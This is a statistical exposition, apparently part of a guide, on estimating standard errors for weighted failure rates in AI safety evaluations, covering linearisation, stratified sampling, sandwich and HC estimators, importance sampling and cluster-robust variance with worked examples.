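*Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions* (2023) points out that the Hájek estimator, as a ratio of two random quantities, has no exact formula for its variance. The standard remedy is linearisation, which replaces the ratio by a sum that behaves almost identically in large samples. Write p for the true failure rate of the log and p̂ for the estimate. Then

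p̂ − p = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p) / Σ wᵢ

holds exactly. The denominator is close to N in a large sample. Replacing it by N introduces an error that shrinks faster than p̂ − p itself, and leaves

p̂ − p ≈ (1/N) Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)

The right-hand side is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applied to the residuals yᵢ − p, so the same variance formula applies with residuals in place of outcomes. Since p and N are generally unknown, the evaluator substitutes p̂ for p and W = Σ wᵢ for N.

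For independent draws, the variance estimate is the sum of the squared weighted residuals. A prompt's residual is its outcome minus the weighted rate. Its weighted residual is the residual times the prompt's weight, divided by W, which is roughly how much that prompt raises or lowers the rate. The table shows the calculation for Case 1, with weighted residuals in percentage points.

| Case 1 prompts | Number | Residual | Weighted residual | Sum of squares |
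|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, failure | 50 | 0.9882 | 0.0040 | 0.0008 |
| Risky, acceptable | 450 | −0.0118 | −0.00005 | 0.0000 |
| Ordinary, failure | 5 | 0.9882 | 0.1937 | 0.1876 |
| Ordinary, acceptable | 495 | −0.0118 | −0.0023 | 0.0026 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 0.1910 |

The square root of 0.1910 is 0.437 percentage points. Five prompts supply 98% of the variance.

This calculation omits one factor. The complete formula for independent draws is

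variance = Σ (1 − πᵢ) × (wᵢ(yᵢ − p̂)/W)²

A prompt that was certain to enter the sample has πᵢ = 1 and adds nothing to the variance. In Case 1 the factor 1 − πᵢ is 0.975 for risky prompts and 0.9995 for ordinary ones, and the standard error is still 0.437 points. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, use the same formula multiplied by n/(n − 1), a correction for small samples. Without the factor 1 − πᵢ, the sum is the basic form of the sandwich variance.

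Linearisation is a large-sample approximation, and in small samples its intervals can fall short of their nominal coverage. In *Approximate Design-Based Intervals for Downsampled Cross-Sectional Market Aggregates*, a preprint from the finance firm AlphaGBM, Zeng (2026) applied the formula to daily tables of stock-option data, keeping about 21 of some 210 rows by independent draws. Over 80 trading days, the nominal 95% intervals had 91.9% coverage, and coverage was below 95% at every sampling rate in the study. An evaluation with 1,000 prompts is much larger, but its coverage may not be much better if a handful of prompts supply nearly all the variance, as in Case 1.

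### Draws with replacement

A second simple design makes n separate draws from the whole log. Each draw picks prompt i with probability qᵢ, perhaps in proportion to a classifier's risk score, and a prompt that comes up twice counts twice. Any single draw k yields an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, zₖ = yₖ/(Nqₖ). The Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is the average z̄ of these n estimates. They are independent and have the same distribution, so the ordinary formula for the variance of an average applies:

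variance = Σ (zₖ − z̄)² / (n(n − 1))

This estimator uses no joint probabilities. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) lists it among the classical methods behind its system. For the weighted failure rate, the evaluator sets wₖ = 1/(nqₖ) and linearises as before, which gives the variance estimate n/(n − 1) × Σ (wₖ(yₖ − p̂)/W)².

When the sample is a small part of the log, draws with replacement rarely repeat a prompt, so the formula also approximates the variance for designs without replacement whose joint probabilities are hard to compute. Survey software relies on this approximation. According to SAS's *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure*, the default method treats a proportion as a ratio of two estimated totals and linearises it, assuming that the evaluator sampled a small fraction or drew with replacement.

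### Stratified samples

In Cases 1 and 2 the evaluator drew exactly 500 prompts from each stratum, at random and without replacement. No sample can contain too many ordinary prompts or too few, so the difference between the strata's failure rates does not contribute to the variance. Only the differences between prompts within a stratum do. With Nₕ conversations in stratum h, nₕ of them in the sample and a failure share of pₕ among those, the variance of the outcomes within the stratum is

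sₕ² = nₕ/(nₕ − 1) × pₕ(1 − pₕ)

and the variance of the weighted failure rate is

variance = Σₕ (Nₕ/N)² × (1 − nₕ/Nₕ) × sₕ²/nₕ

The first factor is the square of the stratum's share of the log, because the weighted rate multiplies each stratum's failure rate by that share. The middle factor is the finite-population correction, and the last is the usual variance of an average over nₕ prompts.

| Variances in squared percentage points | Case 1, risky | Case 1, ordinary | Case 2, risky | Case 2, ordinary |
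|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the log, Nₕ/N | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Failure share, pₕ | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| Outcome variance, sₕ² | 0.0902 | 0.0099 | 0.2104 | 0.0020 |
| Finite-population correction | 0.975 | 0.9995 | 0.995 | 0.9994 |
| Contribution to the variance | 0.0007 | 0.1904 | 0.0419 | 0.0324 |
| Share of the variance | 0.4% | 99.6% | 56% | 44% |

The contributions in Case 1 add up to 0.1911, and the standard error is its square root, 0.44 percentage points. The usual 95% interval around 1.18% runs from about 0.32% to 2.04%. In Case 2, the total is 0.0743 and the standard error is 0.27 points. The interval around 3.18% therefore runs from about 2.65% to 3.71%.

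In Case 1, outcomes on risky prompts vary nine times as much as outcomes on ordinary ones, but the ordinary stratum's squared share of the log is 2,401 times as large, so testing another 10,000 risky prompts would leave the standard error at 0.44. A design-based standard error is itself an estimate, and it is unreliable when a heavily weighted stratum contains few failures. In Case 2, the ordinary stratum accounts for only 6% of the estimated failures but 44% of the variance, and that 44% depends on a single failure. The standard error would have been 0.20 points with no ordinary failures and 0.33 with two.

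For independent draws, the Case 2 standard error was 0.32 instead of 0.27. The difference comes entirely from the random number of prompts per stratum, since a sample with more risky prompts than planned has a higher weighted rate. In Case 1, the failure shares are closer together and the risky stratum is small, so the effect disappears after rounding. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (Skalnes and Oberst, 2026) compares independent draws with a design that has the same inclusion probabilities but always returns the planned number of units. It proves that in large samples the fixed-size design's variance is never higher. Evaluators who can fix the sample size in each stratum therefore have little reason to let it vary.

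### The finite-population correction

The correction 1 − nₕ/Nₕ accounts for the part of the log that the evaluator has already tested. It is 0 for a stratum tested in full, because a repeat sample would contain the same prompts. Testing 2.5% of the risky conversations in Case 1 reduces that stratum's contribution to the standard error by about 1%. The effect is large when a stratum is small. If a service had logged only 800 conversations about a dangerous topic and the evaluator tested 500 of them, the correction would be 0.375 and the stratum's standard error would fall by 39%.

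The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that each outcome is fixed. If the model's responses vary between runs and the target is its average failure probability over the log, testing every conversation still leaves some uncertainty. The correction should then apply only to the variance that comes from differences between prompts.

The other is that the target is the log itself. Lumley and Scott (2017), in *Fitting Regression Models to Survey Data*, split the error in estimating a super-population value into the variation of the sample estimate around the finite-population value and the variation of the finite-population value around the super-population value. In Case 1 the second component has a standard deviation of 0.011 percentage points, which is the standard error from the frequency formula. That formula would suit an evaluator who had graded the entire log and was uncertain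 only about what other logs would have contained. Adding this component to the design-based variance has almost the same effect as leaving out the finite-population correction, and the standard error stays at 0.44 either way.

### Prompts without a known probability

These formulas divide by inclusion probabilities, so they fail for a prompt that could never enter the sample. Dagdoug and Haziza name two common reasons a unit has no chance of selection. In undercoverage, part of the target population is missing from the list, such as households without internet access in a web survey. In cut-off sampling, the designer deliberately excludes everything below or above a threshold. An evaluator who tests only the conversations that score highest on a risk classifier is doing cut-off sampling.

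Each conversation is scored 0 or 1, so it is still possible to bound the failure rate. Zeng derives the sharpest bounds for data that a fixed rule leaves out by filling in the lowest possible value for every missing unit, then the highest. If the evaluator of Case 1 had tested only the risky stratum, the results would imply about 2,000 failures in that stratum, out of a million conversations overall. The 980,000 ordinary conversations might contain no failures or all be failures, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 98.2%, even before sampling error. If only 3% of traffic is missing, the interval is 3 percentage points wide, still wider than the 95% interval for Case 1. Zeng's bounds for real market data, computed without the discarded values, were 9 to 26 times as wide as the sampling intervals, though a worst-case bound gives a stronger guarantee than a 95% interval. The usual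 alternative is to narrow the target population to the prompts that could have been drawn, and to say so in the report.

Undocumented filtering is harder to notice. Someone may remove near-duplicates, very short prompts or conversations in unsupported languages after the draw and leave the weights at 40 and 1,960. If the removed prompts fail more or less often than the rest, the estimated failure rate is biased, and the standard error does not reflect that bias.

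Kawano and colleagues measured the consequences on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated responses from language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They treated its 68,371 rated responses as the full population, so that the true averages were known. Participants gave the responses they preferred an average of 81.7, compared with 54.1 for the rest. The researchers then drew samples in which preferred responses were selected at about half the rate of the others, and analysed them as if all responses had been equally likely to be selected. Although the correlation between selection and rating was only about 0.03, the estimated averages were biased and coverage of the 95% intervals fell well below 95%. Larger samples narrowed the intervals without removing the bias.

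If a red-teamer writes 200 attacks, those prompts have no inclusion probability because they were not drawn from a list, so no weight can turn them into a share of traffic. The evaluator can report their failure rate separately with the fixed-set formula. Conversations that a reviewer picks out of the log are easier to include. If the evaluator sets them aside before the random draw and tests all of them, they form a stratum with an inclusion probability of 1. Each then has a weight of 1 and adds nothing to the design-based variance, and the random sample represents the rest of the log.

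If a stratum has only one sampled prompt, its estimated rate is still unbiased, but its variance can't be estimated. The formula for sₕ² divides by nₕ − 1, which is zero, and no two prompts from that stratum could have been sampled together. Resampling does not avoid the problem. For example, the jackknife in SAS also requires at least two units per stratum. Evaluators run into this when they divide a log by language, topic and product at the same time. They can merge similar strata before computing the variance, which usually makes the standard error somewhat too large, or plan for at least two prompts in every stratum. Two prompts are enough to compute a variance but far too few for a useful estimate of a rare failure. Even with larger samples, a stratum in which all the outcomes agree gets an estimated variance of zero.

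### Whether prompt sets are probability samples

Survey statisticians defend the design-based approach because it needs no model of the outcomes. The formulas for Cases 1 and 2 do not assume that failures are independent across the log, that risky prompts resemble one another, or that the classifier is accurate. A poor classifier makes the strata less useful and the standard error larger, but the estimate remains valid. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) describes model-based inference as more precise than design-based inference if the statistical model is right and less precise if it is wrong. Kawano and colleagues add that the design-based interpretation stays meaningful when systems and their users change, because the target is a particular, finite set of prompts.

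Their benchmark study is a fair test of the stratified formula. They treated 9,324 questions in 34 task types as the population, with the answers of Microsoft's phi-4 model as outcomes, and repeatedly drew 10% of the questions from each type, or about 27 per type. The 95% intervals for the separate types had 93.5% coverage on average, rising to 95.2% when the samples were three times as large. The result is encouraging for outcomes of moderate frequency but is weaker evidence for failures that occur once in 500 prompts. The researchers also had to leave out a type whenever all its sampled answers were right or all were wrong.

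Critics can reply that few prompt sets are probability samples. Public benchmarks are collections that someone assembled. Kawano and colleagues observe that evaluators often score only a subset of a benchmark's questions, chosen by another model, and that conversations usually reach a human grader because of a complaint, a flag or a reviewer's attention. None of these processes has known selection probabilities, and the graded data alone cannot show whether a correction for the selection is right. A standard error from the stratified formula would then look as credible as the one for Case 1 but would have no basis.

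The objection is decisive for a benchmark or a red-team set presented as a sample of traffic. It is much weaker for logs, where the evaluator controls the selection. The redaction study needed only two document counts and two target sample sizes to fix every inclusion probability, and Pinterest, according to Kawano and colleagues, estimates the prevalence of policy-violating content from a daily random sample. The extra work is mostly record-keeping. The evaluator has to save the definition of the log and of each stratum, the number of conversations in each, the inclusion probability of every sampled prompt, and every exclusion made before or after the draw. Prompts that the evaluator could not run or grade should also be recorded, because silently dropping them changes the inclusion probabilities of the rest. If the file contains only a column of weights, a later analyst cannot tell whether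 500 prompts per stratum was a fixed number or the result of independent draws, and in Case 2 the result is 0.27 or 0.32 depending only on that difference.

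## The robust (sandwich) variance estimator

An analyst who has only the weights and outcomes can still compute a robust (sandwich) variance, which most regression software offers as an option.

### Deriving the formula

The weighted failure rate p̂ is the solution of the equation

Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p̂) = 0

Failures have positive residuals and acceptable responses have negative ones, and the weighted residuals sum to zero at p̂. At the true rate p, their sum averages zero over repeated studies but is generally not zero in any one study. Raising the rate by some amount lowers the sum by that amount times W, the sum of the weights, so the error p̂ − p equals Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p)/W. If W is treated as a constant, the variance of p̂ is the variance of Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p) divided by W².

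When the prompts are independent draws, the variance of the sum is the sum of the variances. Each term averages zero, so its variance is the average of its square. The analyst sees each term only once and uses that single square as the estimate, with p̂ in place of p. One square is a very poor estimate of one variance, but the errors largely cancel in a sum over many prompts. The result is

robust variance = Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − p̂)² / (Σ wᵢ)²

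As with the precision formula, the scale of the weights does not matter.

Lumley and Scott give the general form for regression models as A⁻¹BA⁻¹, called a "sandwich" because B is between two copies of A⁻¹. A measures how quickly the weighted equation changes with the parameters, and B is the estimated variance of the weighted sum. For a single rate, A is W (apart from its sign, which cancels). Assumptions about sampling enter through B. Lumley and Scott use the Horvitz–Thompson variance for B, which can account for strata and clusters if the analyst supplies them. The formula above uses the simplest B, which assumes independent prompts and no strata.

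In that form, the sandwich estimator is the linearised design variance for independent draws with replacement, apart from the factor n/(n − 1). Because it omits the factor 1 − πᵢ, it is slightly too large when the sample is a substantial part of the log.

Peter Huber derived the sandwich estimator in 1967 for maximum-likelihood estimates whose assumed model is wrong. In 1980, Halbert White applied it to linear regressions in which some observations are noisier than others. Econometricians call these unequal error variances heteroskedasticity, so the basic version is called HC0, for "heteroskedasticity-consistent".

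### The two cases

In Case 1, the squared weighted residuals sum to 0.1910, the same value the linearisation gave, so the robust standard error is 0.44 percentage points. The same calculation for Case 2 follows, with weighted residuals in percentage points.

| Case 2 prompts | Number | Residual | Weighted residual | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky, failure | 150 | 0.9682 | 0.0194 | 0.0562 |
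| Risky, acceptable | 350 | −0.0318 | −0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| Ordinary, failure | 1 | 0.9682 | 0.1743 | 0.0304 |
| Ordinary, acceptable | 499 | −0.0318 | −0.0057 | 0.0163 |
| All | 1,000 | | | 0.1031 |

The standard error is the square root of 0.1031, or 0.32 points, and the 95% interval runs from 2.55% to 3.81%. The stratified formula gave 0.27 points for the same data. The difference comes from the value that each formula subtracts from the outcomes. The stratified formula measures each outcome against the failure share of its own stratum, pₕ, while the sandwich measures all outcomes against the overall rate. Within a stratum, the average squared residual is then

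pₕ(1 − pₕ) + (pₕ − p̂)²

The first part is the variation between prompts in the stratum, and the second is the distance between the stratum's rate and the overall rate. The two parts contribute the following amounts to the variance in Case 2, in squared percentage points.

| Case 2 | Variation within the stratum | Distance from the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.0420 | 0.0144 |
| Ordinary | 0.0323 | 0.0144 |
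| Total | 0.0743 | 0.0288 |

The first column reproduces the stratified variance. The second is the error from having a random number of prompts per stratum. If each draw had an even chance of coming from either stratum, the number of risky prompts would have a standard deviation of about 16. With 516 risky prompts and 484 ordinary ones, and the same failure shares within the strata, the estimate would be 3.36% instead of 3.18%. The evaluator in Case 2 fixed both numbers at 500, so they cannot vary in this way. In Case 1 the second part adds only 0.0001 to the variance.

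A robust standard error that ignores fixed strata is therefore usually too large, and the excess is greatest when the classifier separates failures from acceptable responses well. The overestimate is conservative, but in Case 2 it discards the precision gained by stratifying. To get a standard error of 0.27 from independent draws, the evaluator would need to test about 39% more prompts.

### Leverage and the HC corrections

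A heavily weighted prompt pulls the rate towards its own outcome, which makes its residual too small. The share of the total weight that belongs to prompt i, hᵢ = wᵢ/W, is its leverage. The weighted rate is hᵢyᵢ + (1 − hᵢ)p̂₋ᵢ, where p̂₋ᵢ is the rate computed without prompt i, and subtracting this from yᵢ gives

yᵢ − p̂ = (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − p̂₋ᵢ)

A prompt with 1% of the weight therefore has a residual 1% smaller than if the other prompts alone had set the rate. Three corrections are common.

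| Version | Change to HC0 | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HC0 | none | 0.4370 | 0.3211 |
| HC1 | multiply the variance by n/(n − 1) | 0.4373 | 0.3213 |
| HC2 | divide each squared residual by 1 − hᵢ | 0.4375 | 0.3213 |
| HC3 | divide each squared residual by (1 − hᵢ)² | 0.4379 | 0.3214 |

In a regression with k coefficients, HC1 multiplies HC0 by n/(n − k). A single rate has k = 1, so HC1 exactly equals the linearised variance for draws with replacement. With equal weights, HC1 and HC2 both reduce to p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1). HC3 replaces each residual with yᵢ − p̂₋ᵢ, where p̂₋ᵢ is the rate estimated without prompt i, and gives the largest standard error of the four estimators (HC0 to HC3).

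The choice makes no practical difference in either case, because no prompt has more than 0.2% of the weight. It matters when the weights are very uneven, as in an example from Owen's lecture slides *Monte Carlo* (2018). Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project overruns badly. He makes long task times more common in the simulation and uses weights to correct for this. In his first attempt, one of 10,000 simulated projects had 43% of the total weight.

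Suppose a prompt with this much weight is the only failure in an evaluation. The reported failure rate is then 43%, and the prompt's residual is 0.57. Its weighted residual, which is roughly its contribution to the standard error, is 25 percentage points under HC0 and HC1, 32 under HC2 and 43 under HC3. HC1 barely changes the figure because its correction depends only on the number of prompts. HC3 gives a more realistic figure, but it is more sensible to change the sampling, as Owen did. He lengthened only the four tasks on the project's critical path (those where any delay holds up the whole project) and raised the number of simulations to 200,000. The estimated probability was then 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1% of that estimate.

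The corrections cannot compensate for having too few failures. In Case 1, the five ordinary failures account for 98% of the variance, although each has a leverage of only 0.002. The robust standard error would have been 0.28 points if the sample had contained two ordinary failures and 0.58 points if it had contained nine. HC3 would change these figures only in the third decimal place.

### What the estimator is robust to

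The sandwich allows each prompt's outcome to have its own variance, whereas the precision formula ties that variance to the weight. Because the sandwich multiplies each residual by the prompt's weight before squaring, it also accounts for any relationship between weights and outcomes. In Case 2 the heavily weighted prompts almost never fail, and the squared residuals reflect this. Owen points out that a simpler formula, which multiplies one common outcome variance by the sum of the squared weights, treats the weights as fixed even though weight and outcome both depend on which item was sampled.

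The sandwich estimator doesn't need a correct model of the outcomes either. White proved that in large samples it gives valid standard errors for the best linear approximation to a nonlinear relationship (recounted in Hartman, Hazlett and Sadeghpour, *Inference with weights*, 2026). A weighted failure rate is a regression with only an intercept, so it doesn't depend on a correct model of which prompts fail more often.

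The sandwich estimator does not account for dependence between prompts. Suppose the file for Case 1 also contains a close paraphrase of every prompt, with the same weight, and the model always treats the two versions alike. The rate stays at 1.18%, but with 2,000 rows the sandwich standard error falls from 0.44 to 0.31 points, even though the paraphrases add no information. A cluster-robust variance accounts for the dependence by adding up the weighted residuals of related prompts before squaring them.

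The sandwich estimator also doesn't correct for wrong weights. An evaluator who leaves out the weights in Case 1 gets a rate of 5.5% with a robust standard error of 0.72 percentage points. The interval is 4.1% to 6.9%, well above the weighted rate of 1.18%. Hartman and colleagues make the same point about causal estimates, where their standard errors describe how much an estimate varies under resampling, regardless of its bias. Lumley and Scott add that the sandwich estimator treats weights as fixed, although survey organisations often adjust them using the sample.

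The sandwich estimator does not protect against outliers, although "robust" has that meaning in other parts of statistics. A few prompts with very large weights can dominate both the estimated failure rate and its standard error, and if none of those prompts fails, both can be far too small.

### Self-normalised importance sampling

The same variance formula has a separate history in simulation. Importance sampling estimates an average under one probability distribution, the target, from draws made under another, the source. Each draw gets a weight equal to its probability under the target divided by its probability under the source. An analyst who knows these ratios exactly can average wᵢyᵢ over the n draws. Often the analyst knows the probabilities only up to a constant factor, and then divides Σ wᵢyᵢ by Σ wᵢ so that the constant cancels. This is self-normalised importance sampling, and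 its estimator is the weighted failure rate.

In Case 1, the target gives every logged conversation a probability of 1 in 1,000,000. If each draw has an even chance of coming from either stratum, the source gives a particular risky conversation a probability of 1 in 40,000, so its weight is 0.04. The weight of an ordinary conversation is 1.96. These weights are the sampling weights of 40 and 1,960 divided by 1,000, and they give the same rate.

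For the variance of this estimator, *Looking elsewhere* (2025), which applies the method to quantum simulations, follows most of the literature in using the first-order delta method, another name for linearisation. *Large Language Bayes* (2025) cites the standard result, which for large n is

variance ≈ (1/n) × E[w²(y − p)²] / (E[w])²

where E stands for the average under the source distribution. To estimate this from data, the analyst replaces E[w²(y − p)²] with Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − p̂)²/n and E[w] with Σ wᵢ/n. The factors of n cancel, leaving Σ wᵢ²(yᵢ − p̂)²/(Σ wᵢ)², which is HC0. An evaluator who matches a public prompt set to deployment with known probability ratios can therefore use the sandwich directly, provided that the prompts in the set are independent draws from the source distribution. (Error in estimated ratios adds a further source of uncertainty.)

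The formula omits the small bias that comes from dividing by the sum of the weights. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) explains that this is safe in large samples because the squared bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n², while the variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

A better source distribution can reduce the variance of the self-normalised estimator only so far, because the estimator also needs acceptable responses to estimate its denominator. With known ratios and no division by Σ wᵢ, the variance for a rare event can in principle fall to zero, if the source produces only failures and in exactly the right proportions. For the self-normalised estimator, Owen gives the lower bound, which for outcomes of 0 and 1 is a standard error of 2p(1 − p)/√n. With 1,000 independent draws, that is 0.07 percentage points at the rate of Case 1 and 0.19 at the rate of Case 2. Reaching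 this bound would require a source in which half of all draws are failures, which an evaluator cannot arrange in advance.

The opposite danger is a source that almost never produces some part of the target. Weights there can be arbitrarily large, and Owen warns that the true variance can be infinite. An estimated variance is always finite, so it cannot reveal this. The blog post *importance sampling with infinite variance* quotes a criticism of the common practice of drawing until the estimated variance looks small enough. For any tolerance, the estimated variance is likely to fall below it by a sample size that depends only on the tolerance, even though the number of draws needed depends on how far apart the source and target distributions are.

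One safeguard in Owen's slides is a defensive mixture, which takes a fixed share of the draws from the target distribution. If an evaluator draws a tenth of the prompts uniformly from the traffic, no prompt can have a target-to-source ratio above 10, whatever score a risk classifier gives it.

### Residualising and the choice of what to resample

Hartman and colleagues study weighted differences between treated and untreated groups in observational data, where the weights make the groups alike on background characteristics (covariates). When the weights add up to 1 within each group, the usual robust variance of the difference is the sum of squared weighted residuals across both groups. Each group's sum is the sandwich variance of its weighted mean, so the same formula applies to a weighted failure rate, although the simulations cover only differences.

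Their criticism of the usual practice applies to Case 2. If the weights give the covariates the same average in every repetition, outcome differences that the covariates predict no longer make the estimate vary, but residuals measured from a group's overall mean still include those differences. Hartman and colleagues recommend a weighted regression of the outcome on treatment, the centred covariates and their interactions with treatment, with the HC0 standard error for the treatment coefficient. They call this residualising because the regression removes the part of each outcome that the covariates predict.

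Estimating a single rate involves no treatment variable, and in Case 2 the covariate is the stratum. In a weighted regression of failure on an indicator for risky prompts, centred at its weighted mean of 0.10, the intercept estimates the overall failure rate and equals 3.18%. Each residual is the difference between a prompt's outcome and the failure share in its stratum. The HC0 standard error of the intercept is 0.27 percentage points, which matches the stratified result after rounding. An analyst whose software has no survey commands can use this method if the file records the stratum.

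The main simulations used 1,000 units with six covariates and repeated each set-up 4,000 times under three kinds of resampling. The design-based version kept the units fixed and reassigned treatment, the model-based one kept units and treatment fixed and redrew the noise in the outcomes, and the super-population one redrew everything. The table shows results for the average effect over all units, with weights that balanced the covariate means exactly, effects that varied between units, and a moderately non-linear outcome. "SE ratio" is the average estimated standard error divided by the actual one, and the nominal coverage is 95%.

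| Resampling | Usual robust, SE ratio | Usual robust, coverage | Residualised, SE ratio | Residualised, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design-based | 1.16 | 97.7% | 1.04 | 96.0% |
| Model-based | 1.31 | 99.0% | 1.15 | 96.9% |
| Super-population | 1.08 | 96.5% | 1.00 | 94.6% |

The usual standard error was too large in every row, and across all the simulations residualising reduced it by up to 30%. The pattern was also similar for the average effect among treated units only, where design-based coverage fell from 97.0% to 95.0%. Residualised intervals were occasionally a little too narrow, with 93.7% coverage in one design-based set-up that used matching to form the weights.

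Even the residualised standard error was 15% too large in the model-based simulations. A plausible reason is that the regression was only an approximation, so its residuals contained systematic differences between units as well as noise. Those differences do not vary across repetitions that keep the units fixed. For the same reason, the sandwich estimator usually overstates the variance across reruns of a fixed prompt set.

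For the super-population rows, Hartman and colleagues added a term to the residualised variance. Without it, HC0 would treat the sample's covariate averages as those of the wider population. They argue that the uncertainty other researchers attribute to the weights is really uncertainty about these averages. In Case 2, the corresponding quantity is the 10% share of risky conversations, which is exact for the log and nearly exact for the wider traffic. If someone had estimated the 10% from a small sample, the standard error of 0.27 would be too small.

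The gain from residualising depends on how well the covariates predict the outcome. Hartman and colleagues reanalysed three published studies and compared the robust standard errors with those of an unweighted analysis. In a study of newspaper endorsements and voting, where the covariates explained about half the variation in the outcome, exact balancing weights gave a standard error 11% higher than the unweighted one without residualising and 16% lower with it. Among judges with no prospect of promotion to the US Supreme Court, the covariates explained about 1% of the variation in voting, and residualising barely changed the standard error.

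When weights balance the covariates only approximately, residualising can also change the estimate. In a study of school meals and children's body mass index, with weights based on the estimated probability of receiving meals, residualising changed the estimated effect from −0.17 to −0.05. The shift was small compared with the standard errors of 0.30 and 0.23, but an evaluator who residualises with approximate weights should check whether the reported failure rate has changed as well as its error bar.

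## Related prompts, repeated responses and resampling methods

The sandwich estimator treats paraphrases as independent observations, and the same error arises whenever a file contains groups of prompts or responses with related outcomes. Each such group is called a cluster, and the variance formula has to treat it as one unit.

### How related outcomes arise

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* points out that benchmark writers often generate prompts from a small number of templates and paraphrase families. A model that refuses one member of a family will probably refuse the others. Turns from the same conversation also share earlier text. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) collected three answers per conversation and first treated them as independent. Clustering by conversation raised the standard errors of most coefficients measuring how far models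 mirror their users.

Prompts depend on each other even more strongly when a red-teamer adapts each attack to the last response. The red-team paper counts a campaign of a hundred of these probes as one trial, because the probes are neither independent nor alike. A second trial would have to start again with a different operator or random seed and share no information with the first.

Responses to the same prompt share its topic and difficulty, so *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) puts a prompt, its paraphrases and every response to any of them in one cluster. In one of its analyses, 670 graded responses form 52 clusters. If the responses within a cluster always received the same grade, treating all 670 as independent would make the standard error about 3.6 times too small.

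Clustering matters when related prompts enter the sample together, for example when the evaluator draws a conversation and tests all its turns. The evaluator in Case 1 drew conversations one at a time, so the stratified formula is right for the log even if some users' conversations tend to fail together. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a result by Abadie and colleagues that the sampling procedure, not correlation alone, determines the clusters. An evaluator who wants to generalise to future users would also need to cluster by user, though a thousand conversations drawn from a million will seldom include many from the same person.

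### The weighted cluster-robust formula

The calculation starts from the weighted residuals of the unclustered sandwich but adds them up within each cluster before squaring. For cluster g,

z_g = Σ wᵢ(yᵢ − p̂) / W, summed over the prompts in cluster g

cluster-robust variance = Σ z_g², summed over all clusters

Squaring each cluster's sum gives the squares of its terms plus twice the product of each pair. The unclustered sandwich estimator omits the products, which are mostly positive when related prompts fail together. When every weight is 1, the clustered estimator reduces to Miller's clustered formula for evaluations.

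According to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), outcomes may be related in any way within a cluster, but the clusters must be independent of one another, and the analyst must know which cluster each observation belongs to. If clusters are nested, as when one user supplies several conversations with several turns each, the analyst sums residuals over the outermost group that was sampled as a unit, which accounts for any relationships among observations within that group.

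In a stratified sample, the analyst also subtracts the stratum's average. With m_h clusters in stratum h,

variance = Σ_h m_h/(m_h − 1) × Σ_g (z_hg − z̄_h)²

When every cluster is a single prompt, this formula reduces to the stratified formula without the finite-population correction. It requires each cluster to lie within one stratum. If a classifier flags one paraphrase as risky but not another, the family falls in two strata, and giving the two parts separate cluster labels would make the variance estimate ignore the relationship between them. The unstratified formula is safer in that case.

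### Case 1 with groups of five paraphrases

If the evaluator in Case 1 had drawn only 100 conversations from each stratum and written four paraphrases of each, there would still be 500 prompts per stratum, in groups of five. Each ordinary conversation drawn would represent 9,800 in the log, or 1,960 for each of its five versions, so the weights and the rate of 1.18% would stay the same.

If m outcomes each have variance s² and every pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance ms² + m(m − 1)ρs². Without correlation it would be ms². The ratio of the two is the design effect of clustering:

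design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples. In Case 1 it rises from 0.191 to 0.573 squared percentage points, and the standard error rises from 0.44 to 0.76 percentage points. The usual 95% interval would run from −0.3% to 2.7%. The negative lower limit suggests that the normal approximation no longer suits the data.

An evaluator with real data would compute the z_g instead of assuming 0.5. In Case 1, the answer depends almost entirely on how the five ordinary failures are spread over the 100 ordinary families.

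| Ordinary failures per affected family | Cluster-robust standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.43 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 0.58 |
| 3, 2 | 0.70 |
| 4, 1 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.98 |

Moving one failure from one family to another can change the standard error by a tenth of a point. So few failures provide little information about the correlation, and five failures in five different families are not enough to show that paraphrases are unrelated.

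Ignoring clustering can greatly understate the variance when clusters are large, even if the correlation within them is small. MacKinnon and colleagues note that the neglected part of the variance grows with the number of observations per cluster. With 200 variants of each template and a correlation of 0.02, the design effect is about 5.

### Miller's clustered and naive standard errors

Miller computed both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three public evaluations. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage, and MGSM repeats the same mathematics questions in several languages.

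| Evaluation | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

DROP has by far the most questions and the smallest naive standard error, but its clustered standard error is more than twice that of RACE-H. If all clusters in an evaluation were the same size, the ratios would imply within-cluster correlations of roughly 0.5 for DROP, 0.1 for RACE-H and 0.3 for MGSM. Unequal clusters also raise the ratio, so these figures are probably a little high. DROP and RACE-H both test reading comprehension, yet their correlations differ by a factor of about five, which is a good reason not to use a correlation estimated from another evaluation.

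These tests show that the effect can be substantial, but they are capability tests with equal weights, so they don't establish how large it is for weighted safety evaluations. Miller recommends reporting the number of clusters beside the number of questions.

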